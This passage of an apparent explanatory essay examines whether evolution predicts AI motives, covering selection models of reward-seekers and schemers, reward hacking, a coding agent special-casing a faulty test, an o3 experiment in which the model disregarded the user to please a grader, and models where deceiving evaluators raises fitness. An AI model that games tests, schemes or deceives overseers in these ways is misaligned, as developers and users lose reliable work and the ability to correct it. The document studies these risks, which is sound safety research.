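In nature, the favoured trait keeps changing, so we shouldn't expect evolution to give a mind one lasting goal. For example, some bacteria produce a poison along with its antidote, which lets them kill their rivals. Once only immune bacteria are left, making the poison wastes energy, and selection favours those that stop. Making the antidote then becomes wasteful too. When hardly any bacteria have the antidote, making the poison is an advantage again.

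Sotala thinks people still want many of the particular things that selection favoured, such as healthy children. Training an AI to care about human welfare would be more like selecting humans to care about their offspring than selecting them for fitness in general. Developers can also keep the training criterion constant. He takes this as weak evidence that an AI's good aims would last as it became more capable, but he warns against relying on analogies at all.

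*The Evolution Argument Sucks* also argues that selection spreads inherited traits, whatever encodes them, rather than copies of the DNA molecule as such. If selection favoured the molecule itself, cells could easily carry extra genomes, but they generally don't. The parents in Yudkowsky and Soares's thought experiment, who let doctors replace their child's DNA, might then be giving up less of what evolution selected for than the experiment suggests.

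In the comments on Sotala's essay, the AI researcher Leo Gao accepts most of the biology but doesn't think it affects the argument, because reinforcement learning can also have a shifting target. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, improved partly by playing against versions of itself. A trick that beat weak opponents would have earned rewards early on and stopped earning them once the opponents learned to defend against it. Gao also denies that natural selection favours traits at random. Dark moths spread because birds failed to see them, so survival and reproduction are more plausibly the target than darkness is.

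Sotala answered that AlphaGo was always rewarded for winning, however much its tactics changed. The bacteria are more like a program that is rewarded for winning until it wins consistently, and then for losing. This is a real difference, but his conclusion still doesn't follow, because a drive that once led to good results can persist after circumstances change, whether or not the target was steady. Sotala agrees that this can happen and objects only to the stronger claim that the human record shows AI will swerve catastrophically by default.

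Gao thinks the weaker claim is reason enough to expect serious trouble, because some drives are abstract and don't specify any particular behaviour. People have always feared disease, for example, but that fear only recently led them to manufacture vaccines and wipe out smallpox. An AI with an abstract drive could also start behaving in new ways once it was able to. The eradication of smallpox is a reassuring example, because people from almost any period would have approved of it.

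### Does the human case add anything?

Some defenders of the argument say it does not depend on the comparison with evolution, because many different aims can produce the behaviour that training rewards. Ben Garfinkel, who studies the governance of AI, considers this a reason for concern. He asks whether the fact that humans care about things other than their genes makes it any more worrying.

He thinks it doesn't. If people did care only about spreading their genes, he would probably be more concerned that AI will generalise dangerously. Ancestral life rewarded eating, friendship and looking after children, and humans have stayed fairly close to pursuing those particular things. If they had instead come to pursue only an abstract quantity, that would show that learners can go far beyond what they were rewarded for.

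Garfinkel prefers to consider a wider range of human goals, and uses violence as an example. People who killed at random tended to leave few descendants, because others killed them or drove them out, but violence was sometimes an advantage. High estimates imply about one killing for every four ancestors. Most people today are strongly averse to murder, though strong incentives can overcome the aversion, a few people hardly feel it, and it weakens when the method is unfamiliar, as with a drone strike. He gives this record a B-minus as a guide to whether rewarding peaceful behaviour produces a peaceful AI.

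Evolution may be an even weaker guide to AI than this suggests, because nobody knows exactly what ancestral life rewarded, and AI systems train in very different conditions. Researchers can study a language model's "ancestral environment" far more easily, since they have its training data. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares relying on evolution now to using the average casualties of past wars to estimate those of a war already under way. The average is useful before a war starts, but once reports arrive from the front, even poor ones, they should count for much more.

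The human case still refutes the optimistic idea that a learner will naturally settle on whatever goal best summarises its training, since evolution selected people for genetic fitness and they didn't settle on that as their goal. Critics can answer that our ancestors couldn't have formed the concept of genetic fitness, so the refutation is weaker for a system that can form the concept of its training goal.

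### Evolution as research, a lifetime as training

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed a different mapping in 2021 in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In his mapping, the genome corresponds to the code for training a system, and a human lifetime corresponds to running that code. The engineers who write the code take the place of evolution.

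| Human case | Usual mapping | Byrnes's mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The training algorithm | Engineers and their research |
| Genome | The network's weights | The code for training, including the learning rule and the rewards |
| Learning during a lifetime | Anything the finished system learns in use | The training run |
| Adult human | The finished system at work | The trained network |

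Byrnes expects engineers to design learning algorithms much as they designed aircraft. The Wright brothers borrowed ideas from soaring birds, but they didn't build thousands of random gliders and select the ones that flew. Automated search works best for things that are quick to run and very complicated, such as a program that recognises trucks in photographs. A learning algorithm can take weeks to run and follows fairly simple principles, so automated search suits it less well.

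If this mapping is right, the best human evidence about an AI's aims is how people come to value things during their lives. Billions of people have done this, whereas human evolution happened only once. Someone who grew up with dogs and loved them usually wants dogs to exist in the future, and would probably still want that after becoming very powerful. Most people also wouldn't press a button that gave them endless pleasure if it killed their family, even though pleasure helped teach them what to value. On this evidence, an AI should end up wanting things recognisably connected to what earned it rewards. It wouldn't necessarily want the reward itself, and it would be less likely to want something as remote from its training as sucralose is from survival.

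That is a milder prediction than Yudkowsky and Soares's, but the outer and inner alignment problems both remain. An engineer who gave savannah dwellers a sweet tooth so that they would eat more fruit would not have intended them to crave fizzy drinks. Parents can watch and correct a child for eighteen years and still often fail to pass on their religion or politics. Byrnes says he has no idea which of the two mappings would make safe AI easier to build, and he expects very difficult problems with a network's aims under both.

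Human learning is an imperfect guide to AI too. Children have bodies, need other people and can't read a trillion words. Pope says that human learning is far more informative about AI than evolution is, but still not especially informative.

### Which differences count

| Difference | Evolution | Training a network | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes that build a learner | The learner's own weights | Weakens it |
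| Access to the intended goal | No ancestor had the concept | A language model can learn it from text | Weakens it |
| Correction | Slow and without foresight | Developers can test and retrain | Weakens it while developers keep control |
| Knowledge of the process | No ancestor understood selection | A model may know how people test it | Makes AI look riskier |
| Cost of failure | Billions of mostly harmless failures | One flawed model can run as many copies | Makes AI look riskier |
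| Feedback | A few offspring per lifetime | An error for every word, or one reward for a long task | Weakens it for text prediction, much less for long tasks |
| Target | Shifts with the environment | Fixed for a given text, but can shift when systems train against each other | Weakens it for text prediction only |
| Learning after release | People learn all their lives | Many systems keep fixed weights in use | Matters most for systems that go on learning |

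The differences that weaken the comparison mostly affect how often we should expect training to go wrong. They let developers aim at a goal in ways evolution couldn't, so evolution's failure rate is a poor estimate of theirs. They don't remove the ambiguity in the maze with red doors, which would arise under any method that judges a system by its behaviour.

Reinforcement learning matters more now than when Pope wrote in 2023, and developers increasingly use it to train agents on long tasks. These agents get less feedback per action than a model learning to predict text. If they also keep learning after release and pass what they learn on to later systems, the process would resemble human culture more closely than anything in Pope's account of how developers trained GPT-4.

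## Predicting an AI's motives from what its training rewards

Developers would face the ambiguity in the maze with red doors even if humans had evolved differently. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses the logic of selection to work out which motives training could produce. It does not rely on any comparison with animals.

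### How a pattern gains influence

In this account, selection acts on cognitive patterns, which are computations inside an AI that affect what it does. For example, a cleaning robot's network might contain a circuit that makes the robot reach for rubbish whenever some appears in the middle of its view. If reaching for rubbish earns reward, reinforcement learning strengthens the circuit, so the pattern gains influence because of the behaviour it caused. Selection here doesn't require "offspring", because one network contains many patterns and training changes how much influence each has.

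A pattern's influence is how much the AI's actions depend on it, across many situations. Researchers could estimate this by disabling its circuit and using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the probabilities of the robot's actions change. Suppose the robot reaches for nearby rubbish 90% of the time, but only 50% of the time with the circuit disabled. The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. It would be zero if disabling the circuit made no difference.

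Some patterns are motivations. An AI with a motivation for X, or an "X-seeker", tends to choose actions that it expects to lead to X. The term describes how the AI behaves and doesn't imply that its network contains anything like a human wish. X can be as simple as a closing bracket after every opening one. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that the definition is loose enough to fit any behaviour, so naming a motive is useful only if it helps predict what the AI will do in a new situation.

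### A coding agent with a flawed reward

Their main example is a coding agent. Its reward on each task is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model, which is a second network that rates the work. They draw a graph of what the agent's actions can cause, which in simplified form runs:

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term results

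Deployment is the period when the AI does useful work, inside or outside the company. Reward leads to influence in deployment because the training algorithm strengthens whatever produced the rewarded actions. The long-term results are whatever the AI can bring about during deployment, such as gaining power or, in the field's standard example, making huge numbers of paperclips.

One can predict how strongly training selects for a motive by working out what an agent with that motive would do, then tracing whether those actions would increase the motive's own influence. For some motives, the answer depends on which actions are available to the agent. For example, an agent might want a high number in the log file where the company records rewards. If the only way to get one is to pass tests, training will strengthen this motive. If the agent can edit the log file directly, the recorded number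 will go up but the reward used in training won't, so training won't strengthen the motive.

Suppose a task has ten tests, one of which is wrong and accepts only an incorrect answer. The reward model gives up to five points and likes confident summaries. An agent that wants to do what the user intended passes nine tests, reports that the tenth is faulty and gets three points from the reward model, for a total of 12. An agent that cares only about passing tests writes a special case for the faulty one and gets 13. Three other kinds of agent could get the full 15:

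- A reward-seeker works out what will score well and does it.
- A schemer wants something that it can get only after deployment, such as long-term power. It scores well now because training would otherwise change it.
- An agent with a patchwork of narrower drives likes passing every test and also likes sounding confident. It needn't have any idea that it is in training.

The algorithm receives 15 in all three cases, so it can't favour one of these motives over the others, but it does favour all of them over the motive the developers wanted. The developers can reduce the wanted motive's disadvantage by fixing the faulty test. They can also use inoculation prompting, which means telling the agent during training that it should pass every test, even a wrong one, so that special-casing the test is no longer disobedient.

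After deployment, the three agents may behave very differently from one another. The schemer will probably look for ways to gain power, since power helps with almost any long-term goal. The patchwork agent may keep behaving much as it did in training, although some combinations of drives could be dangerous. The reward-seeker's behaviour is harder to predict when nobody is giving it rewards. Mallen and Shlegeris think it may act as if it were still in training, which would make it easier to control than a schemer.

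The three are not exactly tied. A schemer might deliberately do poor safety research or try to copy itself out of the company, and developers who caught it would probably retrain it. Developers can also set traps that look like real opportunities to seize power. A patchwork's drives may not cover a new kind of task. If the agent knows what would score well there but has no drive to do it, training will strengthen a more general motive, such as reward-seeking. That pressure is weak if developers use only a handful of scoring methods, since a few narrow drives would then be enough.

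### What selection leaves open

When several motives score equally well, other influences determine which one the AI develops. Mallen and Shlegeris call these influences "implicit priors", by analogy with Bayesian statistics, in which a prior is how likely something seemed before the evidence came in.

Some invented numbers show how much the priors can matter. Suppose that, before reinforcement learning, an agent has a 90% chance of mainly having the intended motive, 9% of having a patchwork, 0.9% of reward-seeking and 0.1% of scheming, and that training multiplies the odds of each of the last three, relative to the intended motive, by 100. The intended motive then falls to about 8%, while the patchwork rises to 83%, reward-seeking to 8% and scheming to 1%. If the starting figures for the patchwork and scheming were swapped, scheming would end up at 83%. Selection makes the intended motive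 less likely, but because it favours the other three equally, their ranking depends entirely on the priors.

Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, is one source of priors. Current models still behave a lot like their pretrained versions, partly because reinforcement learning can only reward what a model tries. If a model never tries a particular way of cheating, training can't reinforce that behaviour. Pretraining may also make the intended motive more likely, because a model trained on a clear description of how its developers want it to behave may adopt that role easily.

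A single goal that applies everywhere may take up less of a network than dozens of separate drives, which favours reward-seeking and scheming. Some researchers also argue that scheming is more likely because so many different long-term goals would lead an AI to scheme. One commenter objected that counting goals proves nothing unless we know which ones neural networks tend to learn. This is a serious objection, since there are also countless ways for a network to be useless, yet training rarely produces one that is.

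Pressure for speed favours the patchwork of habits, because a habit takes less computation than a plan. It also favours reward-seekers over schemers, because schemers have to work out each time why reward is useful. A schemer that never has reason to do anything except earn reward may lose its original goal through disuse and become a reward-seeker.

The order of events during training can matter too. If developers catch an agent cheating early and penalise it, it may never try a subtler cheat that would have succeeded. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that their approach won't predict much if early accidents like this usually determine the outcome.

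### Fitness-seekers

Researchers had usually discussed reward-seekers and schemers as the two main kinds of misaligned AI. In *Fitness-Seekers* (Redwood Research, January 2026), Mallen argues that reward-seekers belong to a larger family of fitness-seekers. A fitness-seeker wants, as an end in itself, either to be selected or something that leads closely to selection, such as reward or deployment. An AI that wants to be the one doing the work after release is a "deployment influence-seeker".

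Reward-seekers and influence-seekers would both try to score as highly as possible in ordinary training. Mallen describes an "honest test" that could tell them apart. Developers put the AI on an isolated computer, give it real control over its own reward, and tell it truthfully that they will look at what it does. A reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even though the developers will then know not to release it. An influence-seeker should leave the reward alone, because it wants to be released.

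The test only works if the AI believes it, and an AI might reasonably suspect a trick. A bigger problem arises if developers respond to a failure by retraining until a version passes. They may get an AI with the motives they wanted, or an influence-seeker, a schemer or a reward-seeker that has learned to distrust honest tests. Müller and colleagues fear a similar effect from hunting down unauthorised copies, where the copies that hide well survive. Developers can avoid this effect by not training against the test, but then they still have an AI they can't trust, and a competitor may be about to release one.

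Fitness-seekers can also differ in how much of a task they care about. In reinforcement learning, the return on an action at time t is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. If γ is 1 and the only reward comes at the end, every action in the task has the same return. An AI that cares only about the return on its current action will then behave just like one that cares about the reward for the whole task. But it might be less likely to seize control of its reward system if doing so took many actions, because the last action would have no selfish reason to reward the earlier ones. Mallen doesn't find this very reassuring, since rewarding them would cost almost nothing.

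In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, published in May 2026, Mallen argues that fitness-seekers are safer than schemers because satisfying them often takes few resources, copies of the same AI needn't share a goal, and developers will probably notice them at first. But a fitness-seeker tries to do well only where someone might check. If companies assign such AIs safety research, which is hard to check, they may receive work that looks excellent but isn't.

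### Does reward become the goal?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that people were wrong to assume that reinforcement learning produces AIs that want reward. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward. In Turner's view, reward is a number that the algorithm uses to change the network, not a treat that the agent receives, and it "chisels" habits of thought into the agent.

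In Turner's example, people train an AI to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button each time it succeeds. Eventually the AI learns what the button does and could press it itself. But pressing it would only make the AI more inclined to press it again, and its training hasn't given it any reason to want that. If it cares about getting rubbish into bins, it has a reason not to press the button, because an AI that cared about pressing buttons would tidy up less. Turner thinks people avoid addictive drugs for similar reasons.

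One objection is that developers select for AIs that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that they select just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the goal or, as in the maze, reaching red things. Yudkowsky and Soares predict disaster partly from the fact that people don't pursue genetic fitness, while Turner uses the same fact to show that a learner doesn't have to adopt its score as its goal.

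Turner refutes the claim that reinforcement learning must produce reward-seekers, a claim Mallen and Shlegeris don't make. He expects roughly the patchwork they describe, but disagrees with them about how likely reward-seeking is, which depends partly on the algorithm. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern objected that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. Turner later added a note restricting his essay to methods that reinforce successful actions directly, without planning ahead. Developers commonly train language models with such methods.

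Turner has also withdrawn one of the original arguments, which was that an AI would acquire other values first because it wouldn't know about reward early in training, much as children love their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. But language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner therefore thinks reward-seeking is more likely than it seemed in 2022, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously. Turner adds that an AI that passes a test by writing the expected answers into its program has found an unintended solution, which isn't the same as wanting reward itself. One reader replied that OpenAI's o3 seems to want to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what the reward measures than to what people intend, and that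 this could become dangerous for similar reasons.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) later tested motives more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning, none of which had received safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the automatic grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

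With a version from late in training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing tasks broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. With an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, which is good evidence that reinforcement learning made this model more responsive to its beliefs about what the grader rewarded. In a transcript the researchers chose as an example, the user asked for an odd number, but the model saw that a grader was rewarding even ones and disregarded the user.

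That behaviour is close to what Turner calls reward optimisation, though a hand-picked transcript can't show that the AI does it reliably. The experiment also can't distinguish an AI that wants the grader's approval for its own sake (a reward-seeker) from one that wants it as a means to something else (a schemer). The difference between them could grow during training, because *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports that rewarding compliance can strengthen whatever motive produced it, including a motive to comply only when someone is watching.

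### Motives learned from text

Developers also try to give models good motives directly. Anthropic has its models write some of their own training examples and trains them on documents about themselves, while OpenAI teaches its models a written specification of how to behave. A commenter on Mallen and Shlegeris's article considered this the most promising approach available and argued that it doesn't fit their framework. According to the commenter, it isn't selection by reward, nor is it really a prior, because developers can do it during or after reinforcement learning.

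Mallen replied that much of this training does use reinforcement learning, and that the graph can include any process that gives a pattern more influence. That is true, but the graph predicts less as it becomes broader. If a model is honest because it learned honesty from a document, its honesty is mostly explained by the document and by how models learn from text. The graph is more useful for asking whether honesty will survive later training that rewards something else.

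It may not. According to *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (2026), the character a model acquires from text can drift a long way during reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues add that a reward-seeker might respond to lessons in good behaviour by updating its beliefs about what graders reward, without changing what it wants. Developers would then see better behaviour in tests whether or not the lessons had changed the model's motives.

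### Reflection

Another commenter on the original article thought its biggest omission was reflection, an AI's own thinking about what it wants. Mallen agreed in May 2026, and wrote that reflection might even be the main cause of an AI's motives. Much of what people want comes from culture rather than from selection among their ancestors, and Mallen expects something similar of AIs once they can remember, communicate and learn over long periods.

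Reward-seekers' motives may be especially prone to change. A reward-seeker that has worked at a company for months might see clear evidence that nobody is using its work for training. The goal of getting high reward would then no longer guide its actions. It might act as if it were in training anyway, fall back on its other drives, or reflect on what it wants. Redwood Research thinks the outcome of that reflection is hard to predict. If even one copy settled on an ambitious long-term goal, it would have much more reason to spread its goal through shared memory or messages than a copy that cared only about its current reward.

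Turner's rubbish-collecting AI suggests that reflection can also keep motives stable. It leaves the button alone because it understands how pressing the button would change its motives. An AI that cared about its users might likewise refuse to become one that cared only about scores. Reflection could then protect good motives as well as bad ones, so it matters what an AI wants when it first becomes able to reflect.

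Mallen recommends checking AIs throughout deployment, because tests before release can't show what the AIs will want later. Limiting the private channels between copies of an AI would also make it harder for a new goal to spread before anyone noticed.

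## What happens to value when selection acts on an imperfect measure

Training shapes what an AI wants, but people also choose among finished systems, and they usually have to choose by measured success. Such selection can raise intended value for a while and then lower it in the same population, even if the criteria stay the same. The mathematics of selection therefore doesn't support, as a general rule, either Boudry and Friederich's expectation that selection will increase intended value, as breeding made dogs gentler, or Hendrycks's expectation that competition will drive it out.

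### The Price equation

The short form of Price's equation in the home-repair example assumed faithful copying. The full equation is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

As before, w is a variant's fitness, z is any numerical trait, and a bar marks an average. Here z is a variant's value, meaning how much it gives people of what they want. Δz is the difference in z between a variant and its copies, and E is an average over the whole population.

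The covariance term is the effect of selection. It is positive if variants with above-average fitness also tend to have above-average value. The transmission term covers any change in value between a variant and its copies, with more weight on variants that leave more copies. For example, if a company retrained a popular assistant for each new customer and made every copy slightly less honest, average honesty could fall even though the most honest assistants sold best.

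The derivation starts with a variant that makes up a share q of the population. Its copies make up a share qw/w̄ of the next round and have value z + Δz, so the new average value is the sum of (qw/w̄)(z + Δz) over all variants. Subtracting the old average, which is the sum of qz, leaves two terms. The first is the sum of q(w/w̄ − 1)z, which equals the covariance of w and z divided by w̄. The second is the sum of q(w/w̄)Δz, which is the transmission term.

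The Price equation follows from its definitions and doesn't depend on facts about biology or anything else, which some biologists hold against it. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, quotes critics who compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to score one more goal than your opponent. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, answers that a child learning football needs to know exactly this. He thinks the equation is useful because it defines selection, though he agrees that it doesn't predict what selection will do.

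Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930, follows if the trait is fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so with faithful copying

Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄

Average fitness rises every round until all the surviving variants are equally fit, because the change depends on the variance in fitness, which can't be negative. This applies to AI systems too, as long as their copies are faithful and each variant's fitness stays the same. But no similar theorem exists for value, because the change in average value depends on the covariance of fitness and value, which can be negative.

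### An early gain that reverses

Suppose three AI assistants start out equally common. A careful one has a fitness of 1.0 and a value of 10. A charming one, which flatters its users, has a fitness of 1.5 but a value of 5. A faulty one has a fitness of 0.5 and a value of 2. All three are copied without change, so the transmission term is zero.

| Round | Careful | Charming | Faulty | Mean fitness | Mean value | Covariance of fitness and value |
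|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 | 5.67 | +0.50 |
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 17% | 1.17 | 6.17 | +0.06 |
| 2 | 29% | 64% | 7% | 1.29 | 6.21 | −0.24 |
| 3 | 22% | 75% | 3% | 1.36 | 6.03 | −0.33 |

Dividing each covariance by the mean fitness in the same row gives the next change in mean value. At the start, mean value rises by 0.50/1.00, or half a point. After two rounds, it falls by 0.24/1.29, or about 0.19. Mean fitness rises throughout, as Fisher's theorem requires.

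The covariance changes sign because the mix of assistants changes. At first, selection mostly removes the faulty assistant, which is both unfit and bad for people. Once the faulty assistant is nearly gone, selection mainly replaces the careful assistant with the charming one. By the fifth round, mean value is 5.57, lower than at the start, and it keeps falling towards 5.

After two rounds, sales and mean value have both risen, but the correlation between fitness and value among the assistants still in use has already fallen from 0.37 to below zero. A developer who checked only sales and value at that point might reasonably conclude that sales were a good guide to value, and the initial correlation was respectable for a commercial measure. To foresee the later fall in mean value, the developer would have to measure the correlation again among the remaining assistants.

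Imperfect copying could remove even the early gain. If every copy lost half a point of value, the transmission term would be −0.5, and mean value would stay at 5.67 in the first round.

This reversal needs at least three variants. With only two, the fitter one is either better or worse for people, and the covariance keeps the same sign while both survive. In the home-repair example, which had two kinds of agent, the sign changed only because regulators caught more of the cheating.

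Having more than two variants also limits what the Price equation can predict. *A stochastic version of the Price equation* explains that when there are only two types, the average of a trait determines how common each type is. With three, many mixtures have the same average. Someone who knew only that the assistants' mean value had reached 6.17 couldn't work out the next round without more information. Frank points out that any other method would need the same information. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* gives a similar warning about songs and other cultural traits, because the relationship between fitness and the trait may change in the next generation.

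The final outcome can be easier to predict than the intermediate rounds. If fitnesses stay fixed and copying is faithful, the fittest variant takes over, so mean value approaches that variant's value regardless of the overall correlation. If the charming assistant had been worth 12 instead of 5, mean value would have risen every round. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about proxies in general. An imperfect positive correlation between proxy and target establishes neither that maximising the proxy maximises the target nor that the proxy will become harmful.

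People can also change which variant is fittest. If enough customers learned to recognise careful work and paid extra for it, the careful assistant's fitness could rise above 1.5, and mean value would tend to 10. Lo and Zhao find that rewards aimed specifically at aligned AIs can let alignment survive selection even when it is otherwise a disadvantage.

### Selecting harder

Choosing from more candidates can also produce a worse winner, even when the measure is equally accurate. Suppose one model in a thousand exploits a bug in the automatic grader to get a perfect score, which no other model can reach. A developer who tests ten models and keeps the highest scorer has about a 1% chance of picking one that exploits the bug, while a developer who tests 10,000 is almost certain to pick one.

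*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats a measure's error as the gap between the score and the true goal. If very large errors are much rarer than very good models, the top scorers are mostly good, and selecting harder helps. As large errors become more common, selecting harder first stops helping (the mild form of Goodhart's law) and can then make the results worse (the severe form). A developer can't predict which form to expect just from knowing that a measure works for typical models, because the form depends on the rare models at the extreme.

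*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) finds a similar effect in training on human preferences. In a simple two-case example, optimising a reward that looked predictive during training makes the system's answers less acceptable to people. The reward has a true part and a spurious part, and the harder the system optimises, the more the spurious part can determine the result.

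A score can also fail by leaving something out. If developers select assistants only for speed and accuracy, a slight gain in speed will outweigh any loss of privacy. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who found conditions under which every score that omits one thing people care about leads to catastrophe. The result depends on those conditions, and many scores omit things without doing much damage.

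### AIs that design their successors

The three assistants only copied themselves. Harris models AIs that design their successors, which may have little in common with their designers even after one generation. Fisher's theorem assumes faithful copying, so it no longer applies.

Mutation can stop the fittest type from winning in ordinary biology too. On a tall, narrow peak of a fitness landscape, many offspring fall into the low ground nearby, while on a lower, broader peak most of them do almost as well as their parents. For organisms that vary in two traits, Harris's formula for long-run growth per generation is

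λ = f_max × 2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))

where f_max is the height of the peak, and ν is the square of the typical mutation's size divided by the peak's width. Take a peak of height 4 that is only as wide as a typical mutation, so that ν is 1. A population there multiplies by 1.53 each generation. A peak half as high but ten times as wide has a ν of 0.01, and a population there multiplies by 1.81. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect, known as "survival of the flattest".

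Mutations in DNA are small, and later ones can reverse them. Harris expects AI design to be more like a one-way process and replaces the landscape with an infinite tree. Each point on the tree is a program, with branches leading to the successors it might design, and no line of descent ever returns to an earlier program. If y(t) lists how much of each program exists in round t, the next round is

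y(t+1) = QFy(t)

F multiplies each program by its fitness, the amount of computing power people give to its successors. Q divides the result among those successors according to how likely the program is to design each one. People control F but not Q, so they can refuse to run a design but can't choose one that no program has proposed.

This is why fitness need not rise. Suppose each program designs one successor, which is half as good at whatever people reward. Fitness then falls from 1 to a half, a quarter and so on towards zero, and people have no better program to give the computing power to.

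A program's immediate fitness can also be a poor guide to how many descendants it will have. Suppose one program has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while another has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. If each starts with one unit, the first lineage grows to 3 and stays there. The second is still at 1 after the first round, but it reaches 2 after the second and 4 after the third, overtaking the first.

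Harris measures this long-run success with a *lineage exponent*,

g = lim Z(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

where Z(s) is the size of a program's lineage after s rounds. It is the average factor by which the lineage multiplies per round, and in the example it is 1 for the first program and 2 for the second. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) had already used a growth exponent to study organisms over the long run, because the Price equation covers only one generation at a time.

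A descendant's exponent can never be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes the descendant's. A lineage can therefore lose potential but not gain it. When all the exponents exist, a lineage whose exponent falls below that of the original program ends up with a negligible share of the population, however well it did at first. Measured success can also mislead in this way, because a benchmark can measure how well a model writes code today without measuring what kind of models it would design.

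### When fitness reaches its maximum

Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest level any reachable program could attain if two conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and each program must have at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy that is equally fit and only ever copies itself.

Locked copies preserve a good design even if its other successors turn out worse, and the fittest locked lines then outgrow the rest. If each program instead has only a chance η of producing some successor at least as fit as itself, the long-run geometric average of fitness is guaranteed only to be at least η times the maximum, and average fitness can keep going up and down. With an η of 10% and a maximum of 2, the guaranteed minimum for that long-run average is 0.2.

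Developers could do something like locking by keeping every old model and continuing to run copies. But in Harris's model, locked copies eventually make up almost the whole population. The population reaches maximum fitness, and hardly any of its programs design anything new.

A population can reach maximum fitness without reaching maximum value. Harris writes μ(f) for the average value of programs with fitness f. If μ is bounded and continuous, expected value tends to μ(f*), where f* is the maximum fitness. The three assistants only copy themselves, so they behave like locked programs. Their maximum fitness is 1.5, and their mean value ended up at μ(1.5) = 5.

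The result can fail if there is no limit to the harm one program can do. Suppose the share of dangerous programs falls tenfold each round, but the harm each one does rises tenfold. The expected loss never falls, even though nearly every program is close to maximum fitness. In Harris's own example, a program with zero fitness is infinitely bad, so even a tiny chance of producing one makes the expected value infinitely negative. Real harms are finite, but the average quality of AI systems could still look excellent while rare exceptions did serious harm.

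Unlimited fitness causes a different problem. Suppose a lineage keeps producing new leaders, each so much fitter than everything before it that its offspring make up nearly all of the next round. If 10% of a leader's offspring are locked copies, 5% are the next leader and 85% don't work, then about 85% of the population can be useless at any time while average fitness grows without limit. Harris therefore suggests limiting fitness, which developers might do by capping the computing power that any program's successors receive.

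### Deception as part of fitness

To study deception, Harris divides fitness into two parts, f = f_C + f_D, where f_C is what a program gains from real capability and f_D is what it gains from deceiving its evaluators. With locking and limited fitness, both parts tend to their maximum. For example, if capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 3, a program can reach the highest total, 13, only by maximising both. Even the most capable honest program therefore has lower fitness than an equally capable one that deceives.

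This result assumes that deception increases fitness and doesn't reduce capability. If evaluators caught deception often enough that it lowered fitness on average, f_D would be highest for programs that never deceived, and selection would favour honesty. If deceiving people took effort that a program could have used for real work, the fittest program might deceive only a little or not at all. Harris's model doesn't establish how often deception increases fitness.

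The model also leaves out several things that could change the outcome. Its AIs don't communicate, form alliances or adjust their designs in response to what people do. Designs can't merge, though developers can merge real models. The theorems describe where a population ends up but not how long it takes, so they can't show whether deception would become common within a given number of generations of models.

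### Would objective criteria help?

Harris's advice to use objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, works within the model. If people's opinions don't affect fitness, a program gains no fitness by deceiving them, and f_D disappears. Harris acknowledges that programs could still exploit flaws in an automatic test, but thinks this wouldn't specifically promote deceiving people.

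A criterion can be objective and still be a bad measure of value. The charge for each token in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market involved no human judgment, yet accuracy collapsed. The review *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists both automatic checking programs and human ratings among the imperfect proxies that developers train on. High scores on such proxies correlate with real quality early in training, but superficial features can dominate the score later. Developers can be misled even when no human judges the output. If a coding agent writes a special case to pass a faulty test, its developers see a higher score and may believe the program works.

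When people are taken out of the decision, staff can also no longer reject a model for faults that the criterion misses. People still have to choose the criterion and decide when it has stopped working, so their judgment affects selection anyway.

The advice is best suited to work that a computer can check thoroughly, such as a mathematical proof that software can verify step by step. Even then, the check shows only that the proof is valid, and someone still has to confirm that the theorem is the one people wanted. Where no such check exists, developers might do better to use automatic tests for routine comparisons and have experts investigate a random sample of each model's work at length, since an expert with a week to check the facts is much harder to deceive than a user who rates an answer in a hurry.

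### Eicher's simulations

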